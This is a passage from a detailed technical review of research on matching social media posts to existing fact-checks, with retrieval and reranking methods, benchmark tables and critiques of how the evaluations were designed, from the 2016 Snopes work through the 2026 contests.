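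PolitiFact didn't have this problem, because its articles did not contain the input claims word for word. Someone searching Snopes for a newly posted version of an old rumour could also legitimately use the article bodies. The tests may therefore underestimate how useful a full-text search of Snopes would have been.

### Adding pictures

Vo and Lee wanted to show people a fact-check next to the tweet it concerned. On 8 September 2016, Snopes debunked a quotation in which Barack Obama supposedly refused to leave office if Donald Trump won the election. Two months later, a user tweeted "Keep your promise Barack" with a picture of the quotation, and the tweet got about 28,100 retweets. A search for those four words would probably not find the Snopes article, because the claim is in the picture.

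The dataset came from tweets with pictures to which other users had replied with a link to Snopes or PolitiFact. Three people judged whether each article checked the tweet's claim. They agreed only moderately, because many pairs shared a topic but not a claim. For instance, one tweet was about Hillary Clinton's handling of classified emails, while the linked article examined whether Clinton had given uranium to Russia. The final dataset had 11,167 tweets matched to 1,703 Snopes articles and 2,026 tweets matched to 467 PolitiFact articles.

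The first stage was BM25 again. It ranked the right Snopes article in its top 50 for about 50% of tweets when it used only the words of the tweet. That share was about 70% with only the text inside the pictures, which a character-recognition program extracted, and 89.6% with both.

Vo and Lee's reranker compares each word of the tweet with each of up to 1,000 words of the article, producing a grid in which $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the tweet's word $i$ and the article's word $j$. A phrase that appears in both texts forms a streak of high values in the grid, and a neural network of the kind used to analyse images learns to recognise such patterns.

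The same word can mean different things in two texts, so the model also uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding words. If these embeddings are a distance $D_{ij}$ apart, the model calculates

$$A_{ij}=S_{ij}\times\frac{2}{1+e^{D_{ij}}}$$

At a distance of 0 the similarity is unchanged, and at a distance of 2 it falls to about 24% of its original value. The context-dependent embeddings also help with spelling mistakes. The similarity between "hillar" and "hillary" was 0.86 with these embeddings and 0.3 with the ordinary word embeddings.

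Another neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the model keeps the highest similarity between any image in the tweet and any image in the article. A final network combines this similarity with the patterns from the words. Training uses the same penalty for pairs of candidates as RankSVM, but adjusts the weights of a neural network.

The table gives HIT@1 with and without the text extracted from pictures.

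| Method | Snopes, without | Snopes, with | PolitiFact, without | PolitiFact, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.206 | 0.637 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| Best of nine earlier neural rankers | 0.532 | 0.869 | 0.460 | 0.668 |
| Vo and Lee, words only | 0.557 | 0.899 | 0.471 | 0.711 |
| Vo and Lee, words and pictures | 0.743 | 0.909 | 0.551 | 0.743 |

Comparing the pictures themselves made a large difference on Snopes when the model wasn't given the text extracted from them, but very little when it was. Much of the useful information in these pictures was evidently text. The model scored slightly lower with pictures than without them (0.884 against 0.899) until Vo and Lee added training examples that left out the extracted text.

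These scores cover only tweets whose article BM25 had placed in its top 50. Counting the other tweets as failures lowers the best Snopes result from 0.909 to about 0.81 and the best PolitiFact result from 0.743 to about 0.69. The archives were also much smaller than Shaar and colleagues', so 50 candidates made up about 3% of the Snopes articles and 11% of the PolitiFact ones.

Randomly dividing the tweets into training and test sets probably helped the model as well. The Snopes data had more than six tweets per article on average, so the model had often trained on other tweets about the same article. Such overlap is realistic for a rumour that many people repeat, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle an article published after its training. Sheng and colleagues later criticised the early rankers for overlooking how fact-checkers write their articles.

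### The CheckThat! contests

From 2020 to 2022, the yearly CheckThat! competition included a claim-matching contest, with MAP@5 as the official score. The contest used tweets and Snopes claims each year and added political debates in 2021. The 2020 results come from Shaar, Nikolov and colleagues' overview, the 2021 results from *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021), and the 2022 results from *Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab Task 2* (Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2022).

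| Year | English tweets: organisers' word search | English tweets: winner | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.609 | 0.929 | Not included |
| 2021 | 0.749 | 0.883 | No team beat the word search |
| 2022 | Not reported | 0.956 | 0.459 (only entry) |

The test tweets changed from year to year, so the lower winning score in 2021 doesn't mean that the methods got worse.

The contests overturned the finding that word overlap beats embeddings, at least for tweets. The 2020 winner, Buster.ai, trained a relative of BERT on other fact-checking datasets, then on the contest's tweets. It also used a search engine to find claims that resembled each tweet but didn't match it, so the model had to learn finer distinctions than it would have from random non-matching claims. A team that used BERT embeddings without such training scored 0.298, less than half the score of the word search.

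In *Aschern at CheckThat! 2021*, Chernyavskiy, Ilvovsky and Nakov (2021), who won the 2021 contest for English tweets, measured how much each component of their system contributed. They trained Sentence-BERT on only 800 tweets and their matching claims, using small batches of correct pairs and treating the other tweets' claims in each batch as wrong answers. On the development data, it scored 0.882, slightly more than the 0.861 of their best word-matching method. Reranking with both kinds of score gave 0.941. Removing the word-matching scores lowered this to 0.899, so word matching still helped.

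For reranking, they replaced RankSVM with LambdaMART, which computes its score from many small decision trees. RankSVM penalises a wrongly ordered pair equally wherever it occurs in the list, while LambdaMART gives more weight to pairs that would change the chosen ranking measure most if swapped, so mistakes near the top count more.

Chernyavskiy and colleagues also show how much a word search depends on its set-up. Two implementations of BM25 scored 0.414 and 0.728 on the same development data, and adding titles and subtitles raised the better one to 0.859. The organisers' word search scored 0.818 on these data, so a better one would have narrowed the winners' lead.

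In 2022, the winning team, RIET Lab, used embeddings for the first stage and reranked the results with GPT-Neo, an early text-generating language model. The team used BM25 only to find misleading wrong answers for training.

Debates remained much harder. In 2021, all three teams that entered used embeddings, and none beat the BM25 search. A debate statement often depends on what came before it, like the one that called Trump only "he". According to Nakov and colleagues, follow-up work to Shaar and colleagues' paper tried adding the neighbouring sentences and working out whom each pronoun meant. *SimBa at CheckThat! 2022* (Hövelmeyer, Boland and Dietze, 2022) describes the only entry in the 2022 debate contest, which combined embeddings with word overlap. It scored 0.459, less than half the winning score on tweets. The organisers compared it only with random guessing, so it is unclear whether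 it would have beaten BM25.

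## What the early rankers missed in fact-checking articles

Fact-checking articles tend to follow a formula. They quote or restate the claim, explain where it has been spreading, and dismiss it in phrases that recur across articles. Sheng and colleagues argue that the early rankers performed worse than they could have because they ignored this formula and treated the articles like any other documents.

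Sheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that hot lemonade can kill cancer cells without hurting normal ones. One candidate article contains the sentence "The rumor saying hot lemonade can kill cancer cells has spread over years." Another calls the idea that lemon cures cancer "just a groundless inference". Both articles check the claim. A third says that "drinking lemonade does not lead to cancer", which answers a different question. A program that compares meanings may still rank the third article's sentence highest, because all of it is about lemonade and cancer, while the other two sentences include words such as "has spread over years" that make them less similar to the claim. The researchers don't count how often this happens.

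The criticism is fairer about stock phrases than about quotations. When BM25 is run on article bodies, as in Shaar and colleagues' PolitiFact tests, it scores an article higher for quoting the claim. Vo and Lee's word grid also picks out phrases that occur in both the claim and the article, such as "at a costume party". But neither team's ranker checked for the phrases fact-checkers use to introduce or reject a claim.

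On Snopes, where the articles contained the test tweets, Shaar and colleagues treated quotation as revealing the answer, while Sheng and colleagues treat it as evidence of a match. Quotation reveals the answer if the article quotes the test post itself, but it is fair evidence if a new post happens to repeat wording that the fact-checker quoted.

### How MTM chooses key sentences

Sheng and colleagues built a reranker called MTM (Memory-enhanced Transformers for Matching). A transformer, the kind of neural network BERT is based on, processes text in layers, and each layer adjusts the representation of every word according to the words around it. MTM takes the 50 articles that BM25 ranks highest, selects a few key sentences from each, and reranks the articles based on those sentences.

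It begins with a single transformer layer, copied from BERT, that reads the input claim together with one sentence of the article. Training teaches this layer to predict ROUGE-2, a measure of how many two-word sequences two texts share. In English translation, the lemonade claim has nine such pairs, from "hot lemonade" to "normal cells". The sentence about the rumour has twelve, and five pairs occur in both. ROUGE-2 therefore gives two numbers, 5/9 and 5/12. If $R$ is this pair of numbers and $\hat R$ is the layer's prediction, training minimises

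$$\|\hat R-R\|^2+\lambda\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the layer's weights. The second term keeps the layer close to the original BERT, so that it doesn't lose its ability to compare meanings while it learns to notice shared wording.

Shared wording can't distinguish the "groundless inference" sentence from the irrelevant one about lemonade causing cancer, because neither has any word pairs in common with the claim. MTM therefore also uses stock phrases to tell them apart.

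Nobody writes a list of these phrases. Instead, the program averages the word embeddings of each claim, $q$, and of each sentence, $s$, in the articles paired with it, and subtracts one from the other:

$$r=s-q$$

If the sentence is "the rumour that X has spread for years" and the claim is X, the remainder $r$ should mostly represent "the rumour that … has spread for years". The program discards very short remainders, which come from sentences that nearly copy the claim, and very long ones, which probably come from sentences about something else. It then sorts the rest into 20 clusters and stores the centre of each cluster as a pattern vector. Sentences near one of these vectors might say that a story "spread in WeChat Moments", the feed of a Chinese messaging app.

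After each pass through the training data, the program adjusts the pattern vectors. It moves each vector $m$ towards the remainders that led to correct predictions and away from those that led to wrong ones:

$$m_{\text{new}}=m+0.3\,\|m\|\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}$$

Here $u$ is the combined direction, in which confident predictions count for more.

Each sentence then gets a claim score, based on its distance $\|r\|$ from the claim, and a pattern score, based on the distance between $r$ and the nearest pattern vector. The program rescales both kinds of distance within the article, so that the nearest sentence scores 1 and the farthest scores 0:

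$$\text{scaled}(x)=1-\frac{x-\min}{\max-\min}$$

$$\text{sentence score}=0.6\times\text{claim score}+0.4\times\text{pattern score}$$

The following example is invented, including the sentences and the distances. The input claim is that making a vaccine could kill half a million sharks, and the article has four sentences.

| Invented sentence | Distance from claim | Distance from nearest pattern | Claim score | Pattern score | Sentence score |
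|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rumour that a vaccine could kill half a million sharks is spreading on Facebook. | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Fishing fleets kill millions of sharks a year. | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| We found no evidence for this story. | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Olives also contain squalene. | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

If sentences were ranked by claim scores alone, the one about fishing would come first. Adding the pattern scores moves it to third, so a program that kept two key sentences would choose the one that states the rumour and the one that dismisses it.

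Because of the rescaling, every article has a sentence with a claim score of 1, even an article about something else entirely. The sentence score therefore can't show whether the article matches. For that, MTM keeps the best three sentences on Weibo, or five on Twitter, and passes each of them through eleven more transformer layers together with the claim. This produces new vectors $q'_i$ for the claim and $s'_i$ for the sentence, to which MTM attaches the nearest pattern vector $m_i$. A small neural network turns the weighted sum into a probability that the article checks the claim:

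$$\hat y=\text{network}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,[q'_i,\,s'_i,\,m_i]\Big)$$

The weights $w_i$ are the sentence scores, rescaled across the key sentences. MTM ranks the 50 articles by $\hat y$. Running the eleven later layers only on key sentences also saves a lot of computation on long articles.

### Results on Weibo and Twitter

Sheng and colleagues tested MTM on two datasets. The Twitter dataset is the Snopes part of Vo and Lee's collection, with the text from pictures added to the tweets. Sheng and colleagues removed the verified claims from the Snopes articles, so a ranker had to find the claim in the journalist's prose. This makes the test harder than real use, where the verified claim is usually available.

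They built the Weibo dataset from 11,934 posts and 27,505 articles from many Chinese sources, including fact-checking services run by Tencent and Baidu. Twenty-six postgraduates read the articles that BM25 found for each post and marked those that checked its claim, which gave 39,178 matching pairs. A test post has about three matching articles on average, compared with one in the Twitter dataset.

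The table compares MTM with BM25, RankSVM and three other rankers. Plain BERT takes the post and the beginning of the article as a single input of up to 512 words or pieces of words. DuoBERT compares BERT's 20 top-ranked articles two at a time and adds up the results.

| Method | Weibo MRR | Weibo HIT@5 | Twitter MRR | Twitter MAP@1 | Twitter HIT@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.522 | 0.460 | 0.568 |
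| RankSVM | 0.809 | 0.917 | 0.846 | 0.778 | 0.930 |
| BERT | 0.834 | 0.863 | 0.895 | 0.875 | 0.909 |
| Vo and Lee, words only | 0.856 | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.889 | 0.964 |
| DuoBERT | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| MTM | 0.902 | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.899 | 0.967 |

MTM has the best MRR on both datasets, but on Twitter it is only 0.005 ahead of Vo and Lee's model, one of those that supposedly suffered from ignoring the formula. DuoBERT does better than MTM on Twitter MAP@1, which here is almost the same as the share of tweets with the right article in first place. Its lead comes to about 22 of the 1,001 test tweets. But when DuoBERT doesn't put the right article first, it hardly ever has it in the top five, so MTM is the better choice for someone who reads several results.

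On Weibo, MTM's advantage over Vo and Lee's model is larger, at 0.046. But the annotators saw only articles that BM25 had found, so the dataset leaves out matching articles that BM25 missed. It also leaves out posts with no match among BM25's results. The dataset therefore favours posts that share words with their articles, and quotations are most useful for those posts.

### Where the improvement comes from

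MTM's MRR is 0.093 higher than RankSVM's on Weibo and 0.085 higher on Twitter. Sheng and colleagues removed or changed parts of the model one at a time to find out which ones matter.

| Version of MTM | Weibo MRR | Twitter MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.902 | 0.931 |
| No ROUGE-2 training | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| No pattern vectors | 0.897 | 0.920 |
| Pattern vectors that start at random | 0.879 | 0.897 |
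| Pattern vectors that never change | 0.898 | 0.925 |
| Key sentences weighted equally | 0.901 | 0.923 |
| Patterns left out of the final prediction | 0.896 | 0.922 |

Removing the ROUGE-2 training lowers the score by 0.010 on Weibo and 0.002 on Twitter. Removing the pattern vectors lowers it by 0.005 on Weibo and 0.011 on Twitter. If the two losses add up, which nobody tested, they explain about a sixth of the improvement over RankSVM. Some of these differences are small enough that they could change if the model were retrained, and the paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs.

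The pattern vectors seem to need the subtraction and clustering, because MTM does worse with randomly initialized pattern vectors than with none.

Sheng and colleagues plausibly suggest that ROUGE-2 training had little effect on Twitter because Snopes usually summarises a claim instead of quoting it, which leaves less shared wording to find. MAP@1 on Twitter rose slightly without the training, from 0.899 to 0.905. The design may also limit the benefit. The claim score compares averages of word embeddings, which lose most of the word order, so the model can't make full use of what it learned about word pairs when it selects sentences.

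Most of the improvement over RankSVM probably comes from training, not from special treatment of quotations or stock phrases. RankSVM only learned to combine existing scores, while training on thousands of matched posts and articles adjusted the neural networks in the BERT-based rankers, Vo and Lee's model and MTM. Plain BERT, which doesn't treat quotations or stock phrases specially, had a higher MRR than RankSVM on both datasets, although RankSVM more often ranked a correct article in the top five. BERT may have missed some matches because it read only the beginning of long articles.

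The table can't show how much selecting key sentences helps, because every version in it selects them, only by different criteria. The most direct test would be to run MTM on whole articles, which Sheng and colleagues didn't do because it would have taken too much computing power.

A reranker also helps less when the first stage is better than BM25. *QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a system that used newer embedding models to pick 100 candidates and ready-made rerankers to reorder them. Reranking gave no clear improvement over the embedding models alone. The rerankers were general-purpose, so one designed for fact-checking articles might still help.

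### Key sentences as explanations

Key sentences can save a reader time even if they do little for the ranking. Sheng and colleagues took 370 pairs of Weibo posts and articles in which the article had more than 20 sentences. Three annotators judged whether each of MTM's top three sentences helped to match the post with the article. At least one sentence helped in 83.0% of the articles. The top-ranked sentence helped in 73.0%, the second in 65.1% and the third in 56.8%.

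In one case, a post asked whether an attached video showed artificial eggs being made. MTM picked out two sentences from a fact-checking article, one about the video's spread in WeChat groups and one saying a reporter had found that it showed toy eggs being made. Someone reading those two sentences would know that the article was worth opening.

The helpful sentences were scattered throughout the articles, so a reader couldn't rely on finding them at the top. But the annotators didn't rate sentences chosen by any other method, so it's unclear whether a simpler program would have done as well.

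MTM's failures show a weakness of relying on stock phrases. One post said a Korean professor had claimed that the Chinese warlord Cao Cao was Korean. The matching article collected many rumours about South Korea, and MTM chose one sentence about Cao Cao, one about Sun Yat-sen and one about the invention of Chinese characters. All three had the typical wording of a fact-check, but only one concerned the right claim. Another post said that CNN had reported the crash of the missing airliner MH370 in Vietnam. MTM chose a sentence about a different report on the same aircraft, the kind of mistake it was designed to prevent.

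Later projects have found other ways to shorten an article. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to summarise each article in three to five sentences. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) uses the links in 13,106 PolitiFact articles to locate sentences that rely on a source. Those sentences contain the evidence rather than the claim, so they are more useful for checking a related claim than for recognising the same one.

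### Posts the fact-checker never saw

A fact-checker can quote only the versions of a claim that exist at the time. Someone who repeats the claim a year later may use other words, which should make the quotation less useful. No experiment has tested this directly with MTM, but three other studies give some indication.

In *CrowdChecked*, Hardalov, Chernyavskiy and colleagues (2022) collected 332,660 pairs of tweets and Snopes articles from conversations in which a Twitter user had replied with a link to the article. They measured each tweet's overlap with the article's title and with its subtitle, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, and averaged the two scores. They also checked a sample by hand, since many of the links had nothing to do with the tweet's claim. Their figures imply that about 53% to 69% of the true matches had an overlap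 below 0.3, depending on which tweet in the conversation is counted. In the 2021 CheckThat! data, the most common overlap was around 0.4.

This fits the idea that posts from outside the articles share less wording with them. The estimate is rough because the hand-checked sample had only 15 conversations for each level of overlap. The estimate also covers titles and subtitles, not the quotations in the body.

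Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval*, compared posts that were older than their fact-check with posts that were newer. The older posts were no easier to match, which suggests that fact-checkers' borrowing of a post's words did not help. The best embedding model found the right fact-check in its top ten for 80.0% of the pairs in both groups, and the other methods showed no difference either.

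This is the best evidence that a post's age doesn't matter, but it is weak evidence about quotations because the programs searched only the verified claims. Fact-checkers rewrite those claims, so much of the original wording may already be lost. A platform or a fact-checker had also already linked each of the newer posts to an article, and Pikuliak and colleagues warn that harder cases may be missing.

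Vo and Lee's data contain some of those harder cases. For 1,164 of their Snopes tweets, BM25 didn't rank the right article in its top 50. They tested several rankers separately on these tweets, mixing the right article with randomly chosen ones. Random articles should have been easier to reject than BM25's candidates, but the best earlier text ranker still put the right article first for only 31% of the tweets, compared with 87% in the main test. Many of these tweets probably had little text of any kind, so different wording isn't the only explanation. MTM's score of 0.931 on Twitter doesn't cover these tweets because its test left them out.

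Stock phrases shouldn't have this problem, since a fact-checker's way of dismissing a rumour doesn't depend on how the next person words it. But the phrases do vary by publisher. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) reports that fact-checking organisations have different guidelines and individual fact-checkers have their own styles. Sheng and colleagues trained MTM separately on the Chinese and English articles, and didn't test whether patterns learned from one set of publishers work on another.

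## Reworded and translated claims

People who repeat a claim often reword it, and some translate it. Early rankers handled these versions poorly because they relied heavily on shared words. Rewording in English barely affects the best embedding models of 2025 and 2026, and they find most matches across languages. But they still miss matches when names change, do worse across languages than within one, and often rank a fact-check on the same topic above the right one.

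### Six kinds of edit

Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, took tweets with known fact-checks and edited them in six ways that fact-checkers encounter online:

- Casing: ordinary capitalisation, or the whole claim in capitals.
- Typos: a few or many misspellings, abbreviations and slang words.
- Negation: one "not", or two.
- Entity replacement: a new name for one person, place or organisation, or for all of them, such as "an Oxford study" for "a Harvard study".
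- Rewriting by a language model, lightly or heavily.
- Dialect: African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Jamaican Patois or Singlish, the English of Singapore.

To produce the reworded versions, the researchers gave GPT-4o a tweet and its fact-check and asked for five candidates. A second copy of GPT-4o then removed any version that the fact-check no longer covered or that a social media user would be unlikely to write. For typos and rewrites, the researchers kept the versions with the fewest and the most changed characters.

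Human reviewers found that GPT-4o had made the requested edit correctly in 96.7% of cases. Every version that the checking model accepted was valid, but the model accepted only 55.7% of the valid versions. If it tended to reject the more unusual wordings, the test is easier than one using real posts would be.

The table shows how many percentage points some of the edits added to or took from MAP@20 in a first-stage search of 14,231 Snopes claims. Mpnet and Sentence-T5 are older embedding models, and Mpnet is small and widely used. NV-Embed-v2 is much larger and is based on Mistral-7B, a text-generating language model.

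| Edit | BM25 | Mpnet | Sentence-T5 (large) | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.9 | −0.6 |
| Many typos | −15.0 | −8.4 | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| One negation | +0.5 | +0.2 | −27.2 | −0.5 |
| All names replaced | −12.4 | −9.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 |
| Heavy rewrite by a language model | −0.2 | +1.8 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −5.0 | −8.5 | −3.2 | −0.9 |

Sentence-T5 does badly on negation, probably because its training treated contradictory sentences as wrong answers and so pushed their embeddings apart. This hurts it in claim matching, where one article can cover both a claim and its negation. Capitalization causes trouble for models that treat "apple" and "Apple" as different words, and converting everything to lower case would fix this. Rewrites by a language model did little harm, and Magomere and colleagues compare them to rewording a search query, which often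 improves the search.

No edit lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by more than 2.4 points in this test. Its MAP@20 on unedited tweets was also higher, at about 0.97 compared with about 0.76 for mpnet. So for short English claims, a large embedding model has mostly overcome the early methods' dependence on wording.

The result was worse in a second test, which searched 59,951 full fact-checking articles. Replacing every name lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by 13.0 points and BM25's by 19.2. An article about a Harvard study will probably name Harvard many times, so a post that says Oxford instead will differ from it in more places. Some of this drop may be desirable, because a new name can make a different claim, as with Nixon's and Ford's tax returns. The checking model was supposed to exclude such cases, but it is hard to tell a new version of a claim from a new claim.

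### Reranking edited claims

Reranking can undo part of these losses if the first stage retrieves the right article. Magomere and colleagues tried seven rerankers and used one of the strongest to reorder the top 50 candidates. With mpnet as the first stage, reranking reduced the loss on the Snopes claims from 9.8 points to 1.3 when every name was replaced, from 8.4 to 4.7 with heavy typos, and from 8.5 to 6.3 with Nigerian Pidgin. They conclude that a strong reranker helps but cannot fully compensate for a weak first stage.

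With negation, the reranker caused most of the loss. Adding a single "not" lowered NV-Embed-v2's score by only 0.5 points in the first stage, but after reranking the gap between negated and unedited tweets was 7.6 points. Reranking lowered the model's score on the negated tweets by 8.2 points. The reranker probably treats a contradiction as a sign that two texts don't belong together, and improving the first stage wouldn't fix that. Reranking fewer candidates, or none, may work better when short verified claims are searched with a model as good as NV-Embed-v2. Reranking did help every model when the search covered full articles.

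### Improving a small model

NV-Embed-v2 is slow and its embeddings take up more storage, so the researchers also tried three ways of improving mpnet's results. Fine-tuning trained it further on tweets and their matching claims from the 2022 CheckThat! contest. Distillation trained it to give different versions of the same tweet similar embeddings, using 70,954 pairs of versions. The third method left mpnet unchanged and used GPT-4o to rewrite each post in a standard form before the search.

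Fine-tuning and rewriting together raised mpnet's MAP@20 from 0.68 to 0.89 on tweets with typos and from 0.65 to 0.86 on tweets in Nigerian Pidgin. These tweets came from the same contest as the training data. A harder test used 721 claims and 1,261 fact-checks from Meedan, a non-profit that supports fact-checkers who take questions from the public on WhatsApp and other platforms. These claims differed from the tweets in topic and period and were longer, averaging 150 words against 42.

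| Method | MAP@20 on Meedan's claims |
|---|---|
| Mpnet | 0.525 |
| Mpnet with distillation | 0.539 |
| Mpnet with rewriting | 0.580 |
| Mpnet with fine-tuning | 0.598 |
| Mpnet with fine-tuning and rewriting | 0.621 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.640 |
| NV-Embed-v2 with rewriting | 0.646 |

Fine-tuning and rewriting thus closed most of the gap between mpnet and NV-Embed-v2. Distillation helped only slightly, and adding it to the other two lowered the score to 0.616. Distillation had made mpnet less sensitive to particular edits, but Meedan's claims differed from its training data mainly in subject, length and source.

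All these scores are far below those on the contest's tweets, although Meedan's archive was less than a tenth the size of the contest's. The best method's MAP@1 was only 0.558. Matching real messages to fact-checks therefore involves more than handling edits.

### MultiClaim and the SemEval contest

Most research on matching across languages uses MultiClaim, a collection that Pikuliak and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 205,751 fact-checked claims from 142 organisations and 28,092 posts in 27 languages. Fact-checkers supplied the matches, either through links in their articles or through the warnings that Facebook and Instagram attach to posts. The researchers checked 100 matches and found none wrong. In about 15% of matches, however, the claim depends on a picture or video, so a text search can't find it. Many correct matches are also missing, especially across languages, because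 each article links to only a few of the posts that make the claim it checks.

Peng and colleagues based SemEval-2025 Task 7 on this collection and added newer posts for the final test. Systems searched only fact-checks in the post's language in the same-language track, and all fact-checks in the cross-language track. They were scored by success@10, which is the same as HIT@10. BM25 and GTR-T5, two of the organisers' baselines, searched English translations, while E5-Large, a multilingual embedding model, used the original texts.

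| System | Same-language | Cross-language |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.812 | 0.603 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| E5-Large | 0.859 | 0.637 |
| TIFIN India | 0.938 | 0.810 |
| RACAI | 0.938 | 0.825 |
| PINGAN AI (winner of both tracks) | 0.960 | 0.859 |

PINGAN AI published no description of its system. The two best teams that did describe theirs worked very differently. TIFIN India translated everything into English, picked 50 candidates with an embedding model and had a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, choose ten. It then merged those ten with the embedding model's own top ten by reciprocal rank fusion. If a claim $c$ has rank $r_i(c)$ in list $i$, its combined score is

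$$\sum_i\frac{1}{k+r_i(c)}$$

where $k$ is usually 60 and a list without the claim adds nothing. A claim in third place on one list and fourth on the other gets $1/63+1/64\approx0.031$, while a claim that tops one list and is missing from the other gets only $1/61\approx0.016$. The method therefore favours claims on which the two rankings agree.

RACAI left every text in its original language and used a single embedding model with nine billion parameters, without reranking. Like several other leading teams, it trained its model by contrastive learning, as Chernyavskiy and colleagues had done on a small scale in 2021. For a batch of $N$ posts $p_i$ with matching claims $c_i$, training of this kind minimises

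$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{s(p_i,c_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(p_i,c_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a small constant that sharpens the differences. The fraction approaches 1 when a post is much closer to its own claim than to the other claims in the batch. For example, with two claims and $\tau=0.05$, the fraction is 0.5 if the post's similarity to both is 0.7, and 0.98 if its similarity is 0.8 to its own claim and 0.6 to the other. Some teams improved their results further by adding wrong claims that closely resembled the right ones, and TIFIN India had the best results with 20 of these per post.

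In Pikuliak and colleagues' tests, English models given translated texts clearly outperformed multilingual models. By 2025 the difference between the two approaches had almost disappeared.

Abootorabi, Ghahramani Kure and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, used a powerful language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the posts and rerank the candidates, but still came 21st in one track and 24th in the other, behind BM25 in both. With an unmodified embedding model, the rewriting raised cross-language success@10 on the development data from 0.495 for plain English translations to 0.554. But GPT-4o was given only 15 candidates per post, so its reranking couldn't make up for a weak search.

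### How much the contest shows

Languages with small archives inflate the same-language average. The winner got a perfect score in Malay, which had an archive of 686 claims, and 0.995 in Thai, which had 583. It scored 0.916 in English, which had 145,287.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that systems still generalise poorly to new languages, because scores were generally lower in Polish and Turkish, for which the teams had no training examples. The evidence is mixed. E5-Large, which was not trained on the contest's data in any language, also scored lowest in Polish, so the Polish posts may have been harder to match. But it scored above its own average in Turkish, so the other systems' lower Turkish scores fit the conclusion better.

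Although the cross-language track had 60 combinations of languages, two kinds of match made up 80% of it. By the organisers' counts, 1,923 of the 5,322 matches (36%) were between a post and a claim in the same language, and 2,337 (44%) were between a Hindi post and an English claim. The organisers had deliberately included some same-language matches so that a system couldn't gain by ignoring every claim in the post's own language. A score of 0.859 is therefore good evidence about Hindi posts and English fact-checks, but little evidence about, for example, Thai posts and Polish fact-checks.

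Matching claims to existing fact-checks probably works less well in languages with little text online. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested searches in ten African languages and English and found that even the best embedding models could not search across languages. Its systems searched for evidence rather than fact-checks, but a matching system would use the same kind of model.

### Newer results from 2026

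Another way to match claims across languages is to group fact-checks of the same claim before any post arrives. A post that matches one fact-check in a group then leads to all the others, whatever their language. *Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) shows how BGE-M3, a general-purpose embedding model, can fail at this grouping. It split versions of a single claim into three groups, partly because some said "heart attack" and others "heart poison", and some were in Serbo-Croatian and others in Spanish or English.

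They trained BGE-M3 further on 28,000 pairs of similar claims from MultiClaim, using the contrastive method above. The average cosine distance (1 minus similarity) fell only from 0.219 to 0.199 for matching claims, but rose from 0.422 to 0.522 for non-matching claims, so most of the improvement came from pushing different claims apart. The new model grouped claims better than 14 existing models on three collections, and groups with several languages benefited most. The training claims were mainly about politics and the largest test was mainly about COVID-19, so the model had not just memorised the subjects it was trained on. However, language models labelled that test, so some of the groups may be wrong.

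The 2026 CheckThat! contest included a related task, finding the scientific paper that a post refers to. Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*, won it with an average MRR@5 (MRR that counts only the first five results) of 0.763 on posts in English, German and French. All 10,000 papers were in English, and four of the five first-stage methods they tried worked best when they translated the posts. Training the strongest of the five on all three languages raised its score by 0.063 for German and 0.040 for French but lowered it by 0.122 for English. They used the retrained version only for German.

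Reranking the top 100 papers raised the average from 0.639 to 0.742 on the validation data, whereas reranking barely improved QUST_NLP's SemEval system. Informal posts differ much more from scientific abstracts than from one-sentence verified claims, so the initial ranking of papers may contain more errors for a reranker to correct.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also classify whether a post and a fact-check match. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga tested this on 1,000 English pairs, half of which matched, in *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (2025). Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached an F1 of 97.2% with ten examples in its prompt. A smaller model that the researchers trained on 1,790 pairs reached 96.2%, a difference of about ten pairs.

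These high scores are partly due to easy test pairs. The researchers made the non-matching pairs by giving each tweet the verified claim of a different tweet, so most pairs probably had nothing in common. Llama 3 8B scored from 36.2% to 91.8% on the same pairs depending on the wording of the prompt, and prompts with "true or false" led some models to judge whether the claim was true instead of whether the two texts matched. In one case, a model rejected a match between two texts about speed cameras on two British motorways because one gave a limit of 70 miles per hour and the other 72.

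Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, set a harder test. They used an embedding model to find the fact-checks most similar to each post, and six people marked 16,000 of these pairs, in 20 languages, as relevant or irrelevant. Only 16% were relevant, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would have a macro-F1 of about 46%. The best of seven open language models reached 83.2% when the post and fact-check were in the same language and 80.5% when the languages differed. The annotators agreed only moderately well, so some of the apparent errors are matters of opinion.

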